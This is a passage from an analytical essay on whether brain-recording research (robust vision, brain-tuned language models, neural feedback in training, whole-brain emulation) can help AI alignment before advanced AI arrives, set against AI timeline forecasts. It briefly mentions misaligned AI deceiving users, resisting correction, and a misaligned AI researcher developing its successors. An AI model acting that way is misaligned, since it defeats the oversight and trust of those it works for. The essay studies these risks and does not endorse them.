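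The gains in these experiments came from recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and in one case about 14 at a time, so useful findings don't necessarily need far larger recordings than any that exist. Noise was a more obvious limit than the number of neurons. Li and colleagues found that the similarities between images varied much less across different sets of neurons than across repeated viewings recorded from the same neurons. Recording more neurons could still help, because averaging over them cancels some of the noise, but so can showing each image more often or training a better digital twin.

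The other limit was that developers had alternatives that don't need brain recordings. Adversarial training alone gives more protection than any of these methods has been shown to add to it, and pixel similarities give the same protection as mouse neurons with almost no effort. Larger recordings would not remove either problem unless they captured something about robust vision that developers can't get more easily another way.

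### Language models tuned on brain scans

Robust vision is only a small part of alignment. A system that recognises every object correctly can still pursue a goal that nobody intended, deceive its users or resist correction. Language is more relevant to these problems, but researchers studying it use fMRI scans, which don't show single neurons.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models to predict the brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models could then predict a new person's brain activity with about a fifth of the usual data. They also improved on two tests of speech processing. With enough scans, they did as well on these tests as models tuned to imitate the internal activity of Llama 2, an existing language model. Imitating Llama 2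 requires no scanner, so a cheaper method again matched the brain data.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained three small language models to keep predicting text while making their internal activity as useless as possible for predicting fMRI scans of people reading the same text. As a control, they put other copies through the same training with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the less brain-like models did worse overall, although the results for one of the three models were weak or inconsistent. Models whose activity was instead tuned to predict the scans better beat the control in every setting, but they didn't always beat the original model.

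Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for language ability. Part of their result has a simpler explanation. Brain activity during reading reflects what the text means, so a model that discards whatever predicts the scans probably discards some of the meaning too. Their paper cites Mineault and colleagues for the idea that brain-like models may be safer, but the experiments tested language skills, not safety.

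### Moral judgement and human feedback

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues dealt more directly with human values, using fMRI scans of people who had read short scenarios and judged how wrong each action was. The team tuned four language models on these scans, on a set of written moral questions, or on both. Adding the scans raised the average score on the main set of test questions for two of the models and lowered it for the other two, with large differences between runs. It also did not make the models noticeably more like the brain. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.271 before any tuning and 0.273 after tuning on both kinds of data.

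The failure is weak evidence against the approach, because the models were small even for 2024 and the dataset was limited. Karpov and colleagues recommend collecting more data on moral reasoning. More scans of people making varied judgements would provide that, but recording more neurons at once would not. Even success would not have shown how the models would behave, since a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently when it has a task to complete.

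Another idea is to use brain signals as feedback. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording the raters' brains as well. Signs of satisfaction would raise the reward for an answer, and signs of distress would lower it. An EEG headset would add little to the cost, while fMRI would give more detail but require raters to lie still in a scanner. The proposal has no results so far.

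Simpler versions already exist in robotics. When a person notices an error, their brain produces a recognisable EEG signal. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) cites work in which adding this signal to human feedback made training more efficient. The paper itself instead uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain, and relates these measurements to how well an artificial agent is performing.

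Brain signals might reveal reactions that raters don't report, or reveal reactions faster than raters' reports do. They are less promising for honesty and oversight, which none of these experiments measured. A rater's brain can register an error only if the rater notices it, so the signal would be missing when an AI system's work is too hard for people to check or when the system deceives them.

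## Whether recording-based research can help in time

So far, developers can get most of what brain recordings offer AI safety more cheaply in other ways. To help in time, researchers would have to find something that recordings do better and turn it into a usable method before advanced AI arrives. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the second half of the century.

### When advanced AI might arrive

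AI can already do some work that very few people can. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. In May, an Anthropic model reached 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

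Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give one of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

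Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect was under 4% even in the team's most aggressive model. A forecast that moves this far on one uncertain estimate could also move back. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead still gave a 20% chance that an earlier milestone would not come before 2035. That milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.

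On Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 when last recorded in July 2026. To count, a single system must pass four tests, including holding a long conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person and assembling a model car with a robot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February median as 2033, so the median moved more than two years earlier in about five months.

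The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is about 20%.

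| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes four tests, one of them physical | median of November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at an affordable price | median of 2047, if before 2100 |
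| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | the same | median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. Beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard as meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, leaving aside its condition on price, yet the two dates are about twenty years apart.

The later dates are probably too late. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a maths problem as hard as a Millennium problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to such a problem in 2026. But Lifland's team estimates that progress has been only 70% to 90% as fast as in AI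 2027, a scenario the team published in 2025.

It is much less clear how far to move the later dates. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and a question about whole occupations may be more like those forecasts than the ones about mathematics.

The deadline for alignment research may also come before AI meets any of the broader definitions. Lifland and colleagues worry most about a company using a misaligned AI researcher to develop its successors, since people would then have little control over what those successors are like. On that view, an alignment method has to be ready by the time AI can take over AI research, even if AI can't yet do every other office job.

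### How far recordings would get

Suppose advanced AI arrives in 3, 10 or 20 years, that is, at the end of 2029, 2036 or 2046. The first date is later than Lifland and colleagues expect and about a year earlier than the Metaculus median. The last is close to the superforecasters' median. If the trends held, the number of neurons recorded at once would grow by these factors in the meantime:

| Advanced AI arrives in | Electrodes, doubling every 7 years | Electrodes, doubling every 5.2 years | Imaging, doubling every 2 years | Imaging, doubling every 1.6 years |
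|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.8× | 3.7× |
| 10 years | 2.7× | 3.8× | 32× | 76× |
| 20 years | 7× | 14× | 1,000× | 5,800× |

The largest growth factors for imaging are only extrapolations, because growing 76-fold from a million neurons would exceed the number in a mouse's brain. Imaging in mice can grow only about eightfold, to the eight million neurons of the neocortex, before it needs a way to reach deeper tissue. If the trend held, it would reach that limit in five or six years.

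Electrode recording is further from any such ceiling, but the number of neurons it can record grows slowly. If that number doubled every 5.2 years from the 1,139 neurons that Chang and colleagues recorded in mice, it would reach about 1,700 by the end of 2029, 4,300 by 2036 and 16,000 by 2046.

### From a recording to a method

These factors overstate what researchers could use, because a recording made on the day advanced AI arrives would come too late to help. Researchers would first have to analyse it, publish a finding, turn the finding into a training method and test that method on AI.

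A project on larval zebrafish shows how long the early steps can take. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus began it in 2019 to record a fish's neurons and then map the wiring of the same brain. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. In March 2025 they published ZAPBench, a test of how well models can predict the fish's activity. They expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. The project took about six years to produce a public benchmark, which is still some way from a finding about behaviour and further from a method for training AI.

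The zebrafish project was the first of its kind, and Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper. Going from recordings to a trained network can also be quick. Li and colleagues recorded mouse neurons and used the recordings to train a more robust network in a single study, published in 2019. But developers may never adopt a method that works in a paper. Seven years later, the standard defence against adversarial images is still adversarial training.

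If advanced AI is A years away, a project takes L years, and recordings double every T years, then the largest increase in recording size that can still be useful is

K = 2^((A − L) / T)

If L is six years, as in the zebrafish project, the three-year case leaves no time for growth. A project that had to deliver by the end of 2029 would have needed to begin in 2023. The ten-year case leaves four years of growth, enough for electrode counts to rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 and imaging counts by a factor of 4 to 6. In the twenty-year case, electrode counts rise by a factor of 4 to 6.5, and imaging has time to reach its ceiling in the mouse cortex.

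Shortening the project to two years doesn't change the three-year case much. It leaves one year of growth, which adds 10% to 14% to electrode counts and about 50% to imaging counts. Anyone who expects advanced AI by 2029 should therefore plan around the equipment laboratories already have.

### Whole-brain emulation

The clearest case for doubting that neuroscience can help in time is emulation. Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives dates for each step and calls those for mice and humans optimistic.

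| Brain | First convincing emulation | Approximate cost | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 3 to 8 years from early 2026 | $100 million | depends on funding and some technical breakthroughs |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion | ten years later, ten times the cost |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later, ten times the cost |

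The dates for the mouse and the human also assume that someone first succeeds with a fly or a fish. Even in the twenty-year case, advanced AI would arrive slightly before the first human emulation on the optimistic schedule. Given the error bars, the emulation could slip to anywhere between the late 2060s and the end of the century. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a generic member of the species, without any individual's memories or personality. That would rule out copying a trusted person, one of the more ambitious hopes for alignment.

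*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, whose author posts on LessWrong as djbinder, builds on Schons's dates. The most original part of the argument concerns what happens after AGI. One might hope that AGI would finish the job within weeks, but djbinder thinks that some of the steps would still take months:

- Working out the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown for experiments need 1 to 3 months to mature and researchers would need at least two batches.
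- Testing the whole procedure on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, even with a huge number of microscopes working in parallel.

The steps would take 7 to 20 months in total, since each largely depends on the one before. That is a long time if AI is improving quickly by then. Emulations would also be expensive to run, and djbinder estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person.

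The rules by which neurons change look like the hardest part. Most existing brain models keep every connection at a fixed strength, so they can't learn or form memories, and djbinder expects them to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. To model learning properly, researchers would need to know how individual synapses change over hours and days. Neither a wiring map of a dead brain nor a larger recording of spikes would provide that information.

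The date of human emulation also depends on whether researchers can infer neural activity from the structure and chemistry of dead brains. Schons considers single-neuron recordings of a whole mammal's brain infeasible in the near term and expects researchers to rely increasingly on this kind of inference, though he calls it speculative. If it works, emulation could come long before electrodes or microscopes can record a whole human brain. If it fails, the late 2040s would be far too early an estimate.

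Schons took up emulation because he hoped it would reduce the risks from advanced AI. He writes that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on emulation's value for medicine and science. Because he drew up the schedule himself, his doubt makes it hard to argue that emulation should be central to plans for alignment in the next twenty years.

The case against emulation doesn't apply to the other proposals, though. As djbinder also accepts, anything neuroscientists discover about how the brain produces rewards and values would be available long before a finished emulation. Those discoveries require data from particular neurons and well-designed experiments, so we can't use the schedule for emulating a brain to predict when they will happen.

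### Whether a concerted effort could break the trend

In a LessWrong summary of their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues agree with critics that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to affect AI. They attribute this pace to how scientists have organised and funded the work. Most of it takes place in separate academic laboratories, and they would like national laboratories, non-profits or start-ups to build the tools and collect the data on a larger scale. An essay in The Transmitter makes a similar case, arguing that scientists still know little about the abilities that matter most for AI safety, such as how people balance competing rewards or simulate other minds in order to cooperate, and that new tools make it increasingly feasible to study them at scale.

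Much depends on how soon such an effort could produce results. Mineault and colleagues think it could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. Suppose it took three years to set up, with neuron counts still doubling every 5.2 years until then. Electrodes would record about 1,700 neurons at the end of 2029, the same as without the effort. By 2036 they would record about 19,000 instead of 4,300, and by 2046 about 600,000 instead of 16,000. The plan would therefore make no difference if advanced AI arrived in three years, but a large one if it took twenty. DARPA's 2016 programme came nowhere near its target of a million neurons, which is a reason to treat the later figures as a best case.

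Advocates of neurotechnology research reached a compatible estimate in 2022. They thought that with a concerted effort, technologies then in clinical trials or earlier development could meaningfully help AI safety within 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Without such an effort, they expected large effects on society to take one to five decades, because medical devices have usually spread slowly. For example, surgeons implanted the first experimental device to restore hearing in 1957, but the US regulator did not approve cochlear implants until 1984. Alignment research could move faster, since a few laboratories can use a new probe long before doctors can prescribe it. Four years later, however, nobody has made the concerted effort that the shorter estimate assumed. On the same estimate, a programme that began now could help between 2036 and 2046.

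AI could speed up some of this work, so the growth of training compute could also help neuroscience. The best example is proofreading, in which people correct software's mistakes in tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. Proofreading a mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more, according to Schons, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts the human work about 80-fold. That would bring it down to half an hour per neuron, or some 35 million hours for a whole mouse brain, and Schons expects further progress to automate most of what is left. Surgery and animal experiments don't speed up in the same way, because wounds need time to heal, young animals need time to grow up, and tissue has to soak in chemicals for weeks before anyone can image it. If analysis takes up 60% of a six-year project and AI makes it 80 times as fast, the project still takes 2.4 years, nearly all of it laboratory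 work. Even infinitely fast analysis would save only another two weeks or so. AI could also shorten the laboratory work indirectly by helping scientists design better probes and plan better experiments, but Schons doubts that gains of this kind will multiply across dozens of steps that each depend on the last.

### Working with recordings that already exist

If advanced AI is three years away, recording-based research will largely have to rely on current equipment, which may be enough for some proposals. A digital twin of the visual cortex needs only hours of recording per neuron, networks have become more robust after training on recordings from a few hundred neurons, and someone studying a particular drive may learn more from a few dozen well-chosen cells than from thousands of others. How fast the number of recorded neurons grows has almost no effect on when this work gets done.

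The total amount of data can also grow much faster than the number of neurons recorded at once. If ten laboratories each recorded as many neurons as Chang and colleagues did, for an hour a day, then after two years public archives would hold about three and a half times as many neuron-hours as in 2024, while the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once would grow by less than a third. Two years of recording would leave a year for analysis before the end of 2029.

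The adversarial image experiments that Mineault and colleagues recommend would fit such a schedule. A negative result would be useful too, because it would free people to work on something else.

This view answers the argument that recordings will come too late, at least for research that doesn't need larger recordings. But laboratories have been able to record thousands of neurons at once for years, and nothing they have learned has changed how developers align AI. Perhaps too few people have tried, since most studies of robustness used ordinary photographs and hardly anyone has recorded large numbers of neurons in the regions that produce social motives. Or there may be little to find that developers couldn't get more cheaply from behaviour, text or better training. Three years of work with existing equipment would do a lot to settle which explanation is right, and it seems a better first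 use of money than a larger microscope.

### If AI development slowed down

Most of these calculations assume that AI companies will keep going as fast as they can. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantially slower pace, because they don't believe companies are on track to align an AI that can do the companies' research.

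During a five-year pause, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once would roughly double. The number recorded by imaging would grow about six- to ninefold if the trend held, enough to cover most or all of the mouse's neocortex if microscopes could keep up. For alignment, the extra time for experiments would probably matter more than either increase. The zebrafish team needed slightly more than five years to go from starting its project to releasing a public benchmark, so the pause would allow one more ambitious project.

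Emulation would need a much longer pause, or one that began later. With only today's AI to help, researchers would need some twenty years to produce a human emulation, even on Schons's optimistic date. If the pause began once AI could do all the non-physical work, the wait might be closer to djbinder's 7 to 20 months. djbinder thinks emulation might matter only in this situation, which requires both a lasting worldwide moratorium and some large reduction in risk that only emulations could provide. Both seem unlikely to djbinder. Spending on emulation before the pause would help little, because a capable AI could redo most of the earlier research. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days.

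AI progress could also slow without anyone deciding that it should. Budgets for training compute can't keep growing at their current rate, and most projections have growth slowing between 2028 and the early 2030s. That would be too late to affect the three-year case. But if developers haven't built advanced AI by the time their budgets level off, finishing it could take considerably longer, and AI now expected in ten years might take fifteen or twenty. Recording-based research has its best chance if that happens, particularly if work on the probes and experiments starts before the slowdown.
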